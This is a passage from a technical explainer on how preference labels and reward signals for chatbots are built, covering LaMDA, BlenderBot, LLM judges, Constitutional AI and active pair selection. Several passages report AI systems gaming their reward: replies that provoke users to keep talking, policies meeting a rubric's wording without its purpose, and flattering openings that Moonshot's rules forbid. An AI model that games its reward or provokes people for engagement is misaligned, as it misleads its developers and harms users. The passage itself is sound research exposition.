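Training on the human scores sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β keep the result in the right range. A reply scores well if it fits the context or resembles the reference in meaning. On unseen conversations, ADEM's scores correlated at 0.44 with human scores, compared with 0.12 for the better of two versions of BLEU.

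That advantage shrank when ADEM scored dialogue systems whose replies were missing from its training data. The correlation averaged 0.13 across these systems and was as low as 0.03 for one of them. As a reward, ADEM would therefore become less accurate as the policy changed. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) attacked the metric and found that simply reversing the word order could disrupt its scoring.

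Lowe and colleagues identified another problem, which better prediction would not solve. People often rate generic replies as highly appropriate because such replies suit many conversations, so a model that predicts those ratings accurately will favour generic replies too. An algorithm called GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", yet human raters found 70% of its replies sensible.

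At Google, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) rated several qualities of dialogue separately in *LaMDA*. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and other workers labelled whether each reply was sensible, specific or interesting. Five workers judged each reply, and a label needed at least three "yes" votes. Only sensible replies could count as specific, and only specific replies could count as interesting. For safety, workers checked replies from another 8,000 conversations against a list of objectives, such as avoiding harm and unfair bias.

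The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these labels as text. Each training example contained the conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and a rating of 1 or 0. To score a new reply, the system appends the name of a quality, such as "SENSIBLE", and reads the probability that the next token is 1. Because the same model writes and scores the reply, each score requires processing only a few extra tokens.

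When a user sends a message, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose two candidate replies to the tenant remain, and that their probabilities, invented here, are as follows. "That sounds stressful" gets 0.98 for sensible, 0.15 for specific and 0.05 for interesting. A reply advising her to ask for an itemised bill gets 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30.

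- Sympathy: 3 × 0.98 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 3.14
- Advice: 3 × 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 3.90

The advice wins. If the classifier had given the advice only 0.60 for making sense, its total would have fallen to 3.00 and the sympathy would have won. With equal weights, the advice would still have won, by 1.80 to 1.18. The triple weight stops LaMDA from choosing a vivid reply that may not fit the conversation. The formula has no term for truth, so false but specific advice could also score 3.90. Google addressed factual claims separately, by training LaMDA to look them up.

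The same classifiers also selected training data. Thoppilan and colleagues scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text, kept the 800,000 that rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like them. Developers now apply the same kind of filter to preference data. Crowdworkers rated the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, before and after all these changes:

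| Share of replies rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

The fully tuned LaMDA with 2 billion parameters, which had also learned to look up facts, scored higher on all four measures than the untuned model with 137 billion, so good labels apparently made up for a large difference in size. But the scores combine the effects of ranking candidate replies and fine-tuning on filtered dialogue, so they do not show how much each contributed. The raters also answered the same questions that had produced the training labels, and they saw only one reply at a time. LaMDA still sometimes promised repeatedly to answer a question later or tried to end a conversation early, and these faults are hard to see in a single reply.

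### Users' reactions

Users' responses to a deployed chatbot provide a kind of label without separate annotation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, together with the users' messages. They labelled a reply as good or bad according to what the user did next, then trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation up to and including the reply. BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies to each new message, and the classifier selected one.

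The team tried several definitions of a good reaction. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the original BlenderBot's. Crowdworkers could also choose a tie. The other columns give the percentage of replies that GPT-3.5 classified as having each property.

| A reply is good if the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
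|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| exists | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

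Rewarding replies that kept the user talking produced the highest share of controversial messages and no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies provoked users into answering. The 20-word rule gave the largest lead in preference but also raised unfriendly replies from 18 to 25, perhaps because angry users write at length. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, from 34 to 17. With 200 replies in each row, the evidence for this fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise in unfriendly replies.

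A positive reaction doesn't always mean the reply was good, either. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing injustice or a user's misfortunes. All the signals also increased the share of replies that sought information, sometimes off topic. Such replies keep a user engaged even when the answer isn't needed. If the tenant gets the advice she wanted and closes the chat, the first rule in the table labels that advice as bad.

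### From labels to written criteria

An earlier metric, FED, used imagined reactions in place of real ones. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, wrote short follow-up messages, such as "Wow! Very interesting" and "That's really boring", for 18 qualities. They measured how likely DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, was to produce each one after a given reply. The score for a quality is the sum of the log-probabilities of its positive follow-ups minus the sum for its negative ones. FED needs no labelled training data, and adding a quality takes only a few new sentences.

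FED's overall scores correlated with human ratings at 0.21 for single replies and 0.44 for whole conversations. It measured interest better than consistency, probably because Reddit users seldom remark on contradictions. Mehri and Eskenazi warned that a model could raise its score by writing replies that invite the right follow-up. Their *USR* (2020) also avoided human labels, but it combined scores from separately trained models for different qualities.

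Neither FED nor USR was dependable on new conversations. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that the two versions of FED correlated at 0.59 and 0.53 with overall human ratings, but close to zero with ratings of interestingness. USR's overall correlation was −0.23, so it tended to give higher scores to dialogue that people rated lower.

Developers can tell a general instruction-following model what to score by describing the criterion in a prompt. They can describe kindness in a sentence, add a few examples if necessary, and revise the wording the same day. To add kindness to LaMDA's ranking, Google would have had to collect thousands of new human labels and train the model on them.

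A language model prompted to judge dialogue needs no labels for training, but a developer still needs some to test it. Pang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to identify controversial, unfriendly and off-topic replies, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time. When they asked it to pick the better of two replies or call a tie, it agreed with them only 64.5% of the time, compared with 86% for crowdworkers.

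## Turning a language model's verdict into a preference label

A preference label records a choice between two replies, and GPT-3.5 was worse at making that choice than at spotting an off-topic reply. A developer who wants a model to produce these labels has to decide what the model reads and how to turn its answer into a number that a reward model can learn from. Lee and colleagues at Google used a simple procedure that is a useful baseline for comparing alternatives.

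### The labelling procedure

Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general Google model with no special training in rating replies. They labelled each pair as follows:

1. Write a prompt with instructions, the conversation so far, and the two replies, numbered 1 and 2. Solved examples of other comparisons are optional.
2. If written reasoning helps, ask the judge to discuss the two replies, and add its answer to the prompt.
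3. End the prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read the log-probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token.
4. Apply a softmax, which turns the two log-probabilities into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Swap the two replies and repeat the steps above.
6. Average each reply's two probabilities. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for one reply and 0.4 for the other, where an ordinary label would name only a winner.

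The softmax is necessary because the judge also gives some probability to tokens other than "1" and "2". If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.14, the softmax excludes the remaining 0.30 and returns 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8 for the first reply. A developer could instead have the judge write "The first response is better" and record the winner, but this would discard how confident the judge was.

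The prompt for helpful dialogue was a few sentences long. It described the judge as an expert rater of helpful and honest replies, with instructions to discuss both replies before choosing one. The prompt for harmless dialogue included two solved examples and no discussion step. Under this prompt, the judge had to choose the more harmful reply, so a developer who copies it has to reverse the choice before storing it as a preference label.

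Lee and colleagues chose these prompts by testing variants on comparisons that people had already labelled. For helpfulness, having the judge write out its reasoning raised agreement with the human labels from 67.8% to 69.1%, while adding solved examples slightly lowered it. For harmlessness, two solved examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Long instructions defining each criterion helped the judge compare summaries but gave mixed results for dialogue, so a prompt that works well for one kind of judgement may work badly for another.

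Swapping the replies doubles the number of calls to the judge, but the model still costs much less than a person. In the summarisation task, a prompt averaged 830 tokens and the reasoning 61, so two passes cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with an estimated 67 cents for a person. Lambert puts the 2026 figures at less than 1 cent for a model and $1 or more for a person.

### What to do with a label of 0.6

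Suppose the judge compares the two replies to the tenant. It gives Reply A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, so A's label is the average, 0.6. The judge chooses whichever reply comes first, since Reply B gets 0.6 in the second order. A developer who ran only one order would record either a clear win for A or a narrow win for B.

Averaging the two probabilities only approximately removes the advantage of coming first. If coming first adds a fixed bonus to a reply's log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other reply's), the bonus cancels when the log-odds are averaged instead. A's log-odds are 1.39 in one order and −0.41 in the other. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, close to the 0.60 from simple averaging. The two methods differ more when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1. For probabilities of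 0.99 and 0.4, simple averaging gives a more cautious 0.70, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.89.

A reward model can learn from the soft label directly. If q is A's label and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes:

loss = −q × log σ(d) − (1 − q) × log σ(−d)

With q at 1, this is the ordinary reward-model loss. With q at 0.6, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is also 0.6, which happens at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The strength with which training pushes the gap towards A is q − σ(d). A developer could also round the label to 1 or discard the pair, with these results:

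| Treatment of the pair | Gap that training aims for | Push when the scores are tied | Push when A already leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 towards A | 0.13 towards B |
| Round to 1 | No limit | 0.50 towards A | 0.27 towards A |
| Discard | None | 0 | 0 |

Rounding the judge's 0.6 to 1 makes the first push on the reward gap five times as strong, and the rounded label keeps pushing the gap wider however large it gets. If the 0.6 is accurate, the favoured reply is better in 60 of every 100 such pairs, so rounding records the wrong preference as certain in the other 40.

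Those errors do not necessarily average out. If the judge gives 0.6 to the longer reply in each of 100 otherwise even pairs, rounding labels the longer reply the winner in all 100. The reward model then learns that longer replies nearly always win, although the judge only slightly preferred them. With soft labels it would learn that slight preference, which may still be a mistake, but a smaller one.

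Discarding avoids both problems for this pair. But when the judge's verdict is unstable, the two replies are often close in quality, and a policy late in training may produce mostly such replies. A reward model trained only on easy comparisons has little information for ranking them.

Keeping 0.6 as the label is usually the best default when the loss can accept it. However, 0.6 is a probability for the judge's next token, and it may be quite different from the share of people who would choose Reply A. A developer can check this by collecting pairs with labels near 0.6 and counting how often people choose the favoured reply.

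If the judge writes out its reasoning and declares a winner before giving the verdict token, the probability of that token mostly reflects the declared decision and is likely to be close to 0 or 1. If it declares a different winner in each order, the two probabilities then average to a label near 0.5. A judge that was undecided both times could produce the same label. Storing the probability for each order as well as the average lets a developer tell the two cases apart.

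The basic DPO loss needs a winner and a loser, so a developer who uses it has to round an uncertain verdict to one side, discard the pair or change the loss.

### Other ways to get a verdict

A judge can score each reply on several qualities, and the developer can then compare the totals. The best-known example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 in which GPT-4 rated each reply for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique. Developers have turned these ratings into about 61,000 preference pairs.

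In a hypothetical example, Reply A scores 5, 4, 4 and 5 on those four qualities, and Reply B scores 3, 5, 4 and 3. A is preferred because its average is 4.5 and B's is 3.75. The separate scores show that B was judged more truthful, which a single label would hide, and a developer can give truthfulness more weight without running the judge again. But a five-point scale produces many ties, and the judge has to score consistently across replies. Good manners can also offset a false statement in the average unless the developer chooses weights that prevent it.

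A model can also score separate qualities as a reasoning step before choosing directly. In one prompt for comparing summaries, Lee and colleagues included a worked example with ratings for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, followed by the winner. The model's choices agreed with people's 77.4% of the time with that example and 78.0% with unstructured reasoning, so the structure did not help.

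Another method asks the judge the same question many times and takes a majority vote. The answers vary because the judge samples its reasoning at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. Lee and colleagues found that a single answer without randomness agreed with people 78.0% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries. Averaging 16 samples per pair lowered agreement to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and 72.8% at 1.0, and using 16 samples was no better than using 4. They suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning.

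A vote can also exaggerate the judge's confidence. If the judge chooses Reply A in 60% of samples, A wins a vote of 15 samples about 79% of the time, and more samples bring that figure closer to 100%. Voting therefore has much the same effect as rounding but takes many times the compute. Recording the share of votes as a soft label avoids this exaggeration. For example, 9 votes out of 15 give a label of 0.6. Neither method corrects a bias that affects every sample.

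A judge can also work through a rubric. Lambert describes a format for science questions with between 7 and 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry −1 or −2. A rubric for the tenant's question might be:

- The reply explains that light scratches after four years often count as ordinary wear (5).
- It suggests a practical next step (3).
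- It asks for information that she has already given (−2).

Reply A scores 8. Reply B scores −2, or 3 if one of its eight facts covers ordinary wear. These checks are easier to audit than a bare preference, because a housing lawyer can identify which check the judge got wrong. However, the score doesn't reflect anything the rubric leaves out, so two replies that pass every check tie even if one is much kinder or clearer. A policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose.

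### Predicting what the user would say next

A judge can also score a reply through the probabilities it assigns to possible follow-up messages, without stating a verdict. The FED metric worked this way, and Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to make training labels in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*. They wrote ten favourable and ten unfavourable follow-ups for each of three parts of helpfulness: understanding, engagement and instruction-following. As in FED, a reply's score is the log-probability of the favourable follow-ups minus that of the unfavourable ones, but they averaged the log-probabilities on each side and then averaged the scores for the three parts.

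In an invented example, the favourable follow-ups have an average log-probability of −12 after Reply A and −14 after Reply B. The unfavourable ones average −20 after A and −17 after B. Subtracting the unfavourable average from the favourable one gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 3, so A becomes the preferred reply. Some follow-ups are longer or rarer than others, but this does not favour either reply, because the model evaluates the same sentences after both.

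Subtracting the unfavourable half makes the score much more accurate. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, average accuracy on eight sets of comparisons was 66.4% with both halves, 54.7% with only favourable follow-ups and 57.5% with only unfavourable ones. One likely reason is that some replies make both thanks and complaints more probable, and the subtraction cancels the shared increase.

The method needs no preference labels or scoring instructions, and it works with a fairly small model. Zhang and colleagues raised its accuracy to 71.0% by fine-tuning the judge on 100,000 critiques from UltraFeedback, which GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound like a user's remarks. However, this version relies on other models' judgements.

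Like other measures based on users' reactions, the method can reward advice that is pleasing but wrong. Its fixed sentences also cannot represent a user who leaves without comment.

### Where the criteria come from

All of these techniques except the follow-up method need someone to tell the judge what counts as good. Google's helpfulness prompt relied almost entirely on how the judge interpreted "helpful" and "honest". Google's longer instructions for summaries defined each criterion, much like the instructions developers give to human annotators.

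Anthropic's Constitutional AI takes its criteria from a list of principles called a constitution. In the first of the two stages Lambert describes, a model answered a question and then revised its answer several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from the list. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the final versions. This stage produced example replies but no preference pairs.

The second stage produces the labels. A model reads a conversation, a principle and two replies marked (A) and (B), and chooses the reply that is better and more consistent with the principle. Anthropic compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", much as in the procedure above, and trained a reward model on the results. The model supplied the harmlessness labels, but people still supplied those for helpfulness. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models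 in Anthropic's work became much better at identifying harm as their general ability grew, particularly when they reasoned in writing first.

The choice of principle can change the label. If a user asks how to punish a noisy neighbour, a frank answer might win under a principle about truthfulness and lose under one against encouraging violence. When each comparison uses one randomly chosen principle, the reward model learns a mixture of the verdicts, and adding several principles about harm shifts that mixture towards caution. The people who write the principles therefore influence the policy even if they never label a pair.

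A principle specifies what the judge should assess but does not supply missing knowledge. If the judge has wrongly learned that landlords can never charge for damaged floors, asking it whether an answer is truthful will not correct that error.

Anthropic's current constitution is much broader. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. They write that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes how Claude behaves. They also thank colleagues who train Claude to understand it, which suggests that it is used for more than giving a judge its criteria. Lambert reports that Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI while updating the text.

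OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which states how its models should behave. According to Lambert, the company trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer directly to its safety policies. The written criteria then guide the model's reasoning as well as any judgement of its replies.

General principles give little guidance on a particular request, so developers increasingly have a model write a rubric for each prompt. The model may see a reference answer, and one published prompt for writing rubrics requires criteria that a non-expert can check without other sources. Writing thousands of rubrics adds to the cost of preparing the data, so some developers start with a general rubric for each subject and have a model work out the finer scoring for each prompt.

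A well-written rubric can still reward the wrong things. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) addresses this by training a model to write rubrics using human comparisons of research reports. For each question, the model writes several rubrics, and a judge uses each one to score a pair of reports. The model is rewarded for a rubric if the report that people preferred gets the higher score. It also loses a point if the rubric is badly formatted and gains further reward if another model rates the rubric as well made, but neither of these adjustments uses the human comparisons.

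*C2* (2026) also uses binary preferences to build reward models that work with rubrics. Neither method needs people to write criteria, which is useful when experts can recognise a good answer more easily than they can explain what makes it good. But a rubric that ranks long research reports correctly may not capture tact or good timing in a conversation.

### Training the judge on preferences

A prompted judge's verdicts depend on how the model interprets the criteria. A developer who already has some preference labels can instead train the judge to reproduce them. Mahan and colleagues call the result a generative reward model. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it generates its verdict as text, so it can write out its reasoning before choosing.

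The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B and the pairs of replies from UltraFeedback. In the simplest version, the model read both replies and learned to produce the token for the preferred one. In the versions with reasoning, it wrote an argument and a verdict for each pair. The researchers then either fine-tuned it on the arguments whose verdicts matched the stored label, or used DPO to make those arguments more likely than the ones whose verdicts didn't match.

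| Judge | Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning | 52.3% |
| Prompted, with reasoning and a vote of 32 samples | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful arguments only | 67.4% |
| Trained with DPO on successful and failed arguments | 73.9% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored about the same as the best version, at 73% to 74%. Imitating successful arguments brought no gain, so training on the failed arguments as well seems to have helped. One test question asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. The judge trained with DPO preferred "Dolphin and shark" because the other reply named three animals. The prompted judge called the longer reply more comprehensive.

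The main benefit of this approach appeared on kinds of task that were missing from the training data. On these, Mahan and colleagues report that their trained judges beat Bradley-Terry reward models by 10% to 45% and prompted judges by 2% to 6%. Such a judge should therefore be less prone to staleness.

UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so the accuracies in the table show how well a small judge learned to agree with a larger one, although the paper describes the result as matching human preferences. The same training would work with human labels, and a developer who wanted a judge that reflects people's choices would have to collect them.

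A generative reward model compares two replies, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each new reply. Mahan and colleagues show that a developer can get one by comparing each new reply with a fixed reference reply. If p is the probability that the new reply wins, its reward relative to the reference is:

reward = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this reward equals the difference between the two replies' hidden rewards.

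Researchers have released several other models built for judging, such as Prometheus and Auto-J. Lambert finds that few documented training recipes use them. He thinks leading general models have been trained so much in evaluation that developers seldom need a separate judge, except for tasks that depend on private information.

### Letting the policy judge itself

The policy can also act as the judge, which removes the need for a second model. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, a model writes new instructions and several replies to each, then scores its own replies using a judging prompt. The scores determine the preference pairs used to train the model with DPO. The improved model can then repeat the process.

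A policy can improve by judging its own replies because recognising a better reply may be easier than writing one. If it produces a good answer in one out of four attempts and can usually identify it, training makes that answer more common. But the policy cannot correct an error that it misses when judging. If it gets the rules on deposits wrong, for example, it will prefer replies that confidently repeat the mistake. Language models also tend to favour their own replies.

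Results with the follow-up method show how much depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B each write several replies to 100,000 prompts and estimate the follow-ups to them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reply to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. They then measured each model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an automatic test with a correction for length:

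| Source of the preference pairs | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| The policy's own follow-up estimates | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Follow-up estimates from the fine-tuned Llama judge | 34.2% | 34.3% |

Llama improved when it judged itself, while Qwen became slightly worse. Both improved when the judge had learned from written critiques. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on about a million human and GPT-4 annotations, did better still. Pairs it labelled raised Llama to 41.4%, although those prompts came from a different dataset. GPT-4 judged this test, so the figures measure another model's preferences.

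Self-judging also works without stored preference pairs. In one version of direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues used the same PaLM 2 checkpoint as both the starting policy and the judge. They kept the judge fixed while training the policy, and human raters preferred the trained policy to the original.

### What developers document

In Moonshot AI's method for Kimi K2 (2025), the model writes several replies to a general request, and a critic based on the same model ranks them by comparing them in pairs. Moonshot prepared the critic by including public and in-house preference data in supervised fine-tuning.

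The critic uses three kinds of criteria. Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Human annotators write further criteria for particular situations. To prevent reward hacking, a third set of rules says that a reply must not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good reply. The critic can weigh most of these criteria against its own judgement, though Moonshot can make some mandatory.

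Moonshot also keeps training the critic as the policy changes, using tasks whose answers a program can check. The theory is that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics or code will also get better at judging conversation. These tasks provide some training signal that doesn't depend on the critic's own judgements, but they cannot test whether skill at judging code carries over to judging empathy or tact.

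The company acknowledges that these rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedging and favour a single clear answer. In the tenant's case, a reply with the caveat that the outcome depends on her lease could lose to one with a confident prediction that she will win.

Lambert reports that Nvidia has trained several of its Nemotron models using both human preference data from Scale AI and feedback from language models. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM 3. DPO trains a model on preference pairs, but its use does not indicate who or what labelled them.

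The largest companies disclose less. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they want their models to follow, but outsiders cannot learn from these how many comparisons a model labelled, how the developer handled uncertain verdicts, or how often people checked the verdicts. Lambert describes industry practice as more opaque than the research literature and says that many companies regard their human data as a major competitive advantage. He knows of no study that measures the best balance between human and machine labels across a broad range of tasks. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human data as a project grows.

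## Filtering comparisons and choosing which to send to people

Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and adding human data later, but this leaves open which of the judge's labels to trust and where to use human effort. Developers can address these questions in three ways. Dialogue filtering removes bad conversations before anyone compares replies, as Google did when it used LaMDA's classifiers to select training dialogue. Label filtering removes comparisons whose labels look unreliable. Routing keeps each comparison and assigns it to either a person or a model for labelling.

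### What a consistency filter removes

A consistency filter keeps a label only if repeated judgements agree. One version swaps the order of the replies between judgements. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a judge of text and images learns only from pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. Another version requires a unanimous vote from several judges. A confidence filter keeps labels whose probability passes a threshold, such as 0.8.

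Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs. In 700 of them one reply is clearly better, and the judge picks it 90% of the time. The other 300 are close, and the judge is right on 60%. A consistency filter might split the labels like this:

| | All labels | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 700 (630 right) | 650 (600 right) | 50 (30 right) |
| Close pairs | 300 (180 right) | 100 (65 right) | 200 (115 right) |
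| Accuracy | 81% | 89% | 58% |
| Share of close pairs | 30% | 13% | 80% |

The labels are now more accurate, but the reward model has only 65 correct labels on close pairs to learn from, down from 180. It learns from clear pairs to avoid replies that are wrong, rude or off the subject. It no longer learns much about closer choices, such as when both replies to the tenant are accurate and kind but the better one offers to draft the letter at the right moment.

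The close pairs that survive are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones on which the judge chose the same reply in both orders. If the judge favours long replies, it will often choose the longer one both times, so length may predict the winner better after filtering than before. The 85 wrong labels that remain were all the same in both orders.

The accuracies in this example are close to some that researchers have measured. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had four annotators check labels for grammar corrections. Where the annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the labels on which the judges had voted unanimously and 57.9% of those on which they had split two to one. The check covered only 50 pairs of each kind.

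Developers can flip suspect labels instead of removing them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares flipping with removal, using a judge's scores or reward models to find the suspect labels. Flipping helps only if more than half of these labels are wrong. In the example above, flipping all 250 discarded labels would lower their accuracy from 58% to 42%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered 40 million public preference pairs down to 26 million, partly by using a reward model trained only on labels that people had verified. Adding discarded pairs back with their preference labels flipped raised the best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

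### Choosing which replies to compare

Filtering out close pairs usually discards some information about preferences. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models led to worse choices as the share of ambiguous pairs rose. But the researchers made pairs ambiguous by replacing their true preference probabilities with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, which destroyed any information those pairs had held. Another option is to keep close pairs and train a reward model that allows for ties. In simulations for *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), giving tied pairs a random winner distorted the strength of the learned preferences, and a model that allowed for ties reduced the distortion.

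*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared ways of choosing pairs of replies to label and trained policies on the resulting data. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write a reply. A group of small reward models predicts each reply's reward, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. A selection method then picks two replies, a judge scores both, and the new label updates the reward models.

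Suppose three replies have predicted rewards of 2.0 ± 0.2 (X), 1.8 ± 0.8 (Y) and −1.0 ± 0.3 (Z). A method called InfoMax picks X and Y, the pair with the most uncertain outcome, because X's chance of beating Y could be anywhere from 31% to 77%. DeltaUCB, one of the team's two new methods, picks Y and Z, the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, because Y's reward could be as high as 2.6 and Z's as low as −1.3.

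The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward-model figures come from RewardBench 2.

| How the pair is chosen | Policy (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two replies likely to be the best (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | +11.1 | +31.8 |
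| One reply from a large model, one from a small (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Pairs with wide gaps produced the best policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection. A developer should test the selected pairs for both uses, because DeltaQwen gave the best policy but the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its pairs.

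Much of the policies' gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the replies. DRTS gained 25.9 points there, compared with 5.5 on mathematics problems. A language model also supplied all the training labels, so the results are good evidence against choosing close pairs for machine labelling, but human labels on the same pairs might have been more useful. The savings are limited to labelling, since the system still generates 30 replies to every prompt.

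### Pairs built from users' complaints

Users of a deployed assistant often show, without being asked, whether they are satisfied with its replies. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for these signs in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. On 50 test conversations, GPT-4's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The experts' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.70 and 0.54.

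A complaint becomes a preference pair in three steps:

1. The reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected reply, and the conversation before it becomes the context.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "precise and not too elementary answers".
3. A model writes a new reply with this summary as an instruction, and this becomes the preferred reply.

In the tenant's longer conversation, her correction about the four years would mark the mistaken reply as rejected. She would never see the new reply, so the pair would combine a real complaint with a model's guess at what would have satisfied her. Pairs in which the user reacted to both replies are rare. *DRIFT* (2025), which builds on the same data, found only 491 cases where a revised reply turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one.

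The complaints contain information that a judge would miss. When GPT-4 compared the two replies without the summary, it tended to prefer the one the user had complained about.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs, first to imitate the preferred replies and then with DPO. When GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies, Llama 3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 34.2%, and Mistral's rose from 17.1% to 31.4%. When each model wrote both replies, Llama 3 reached 30.1%, Phi 3 stayed level and Mistral fell to 12.9%. Some of the larger gains with GPT-4's replies probably came from imitating GPT-4 rather than from the users' feedback. GPT-4 models also judged these tests, so the results don't show whether users were more satisfied with the trained models.

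Users who give feedback are atypical. About 87% of the conversations contained no sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, while 13,582 contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained satisfaction. *WildReward* (2026) found that 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat were negative and about 82% gave no explicit feedback. Some complaints were unjustified, such as those about a model correctly refusing a sensitive request.

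Long conversations overrepresent people who struggle and persist, since 83% of user messages after the fifth turn repeat a request with some clarification or feedback (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). People's reasons for chatting also vary by site. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts WildChat, where people mostly pursue everyday tasks, with LMSYS-chat-1M, where they come to test models. The tenant who gives up and writes "OK, thanks anyway" may count as satisfied, because gratitude is one of the nine signs.

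### Stretching a few human labels

A developer with a few thousand human labels can use them to help label many more comparisons automatically. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) does this with simple rules. One rule picks the longer reply, another the reply with more numbers, and another the reply with fewer offensive words. Each rule can also give no label. A statistical model uses the human-labelled sample to weight the rules, then combines their outputs into a probability for each unlabelled pair. A confidence threshold removes the least certain results.

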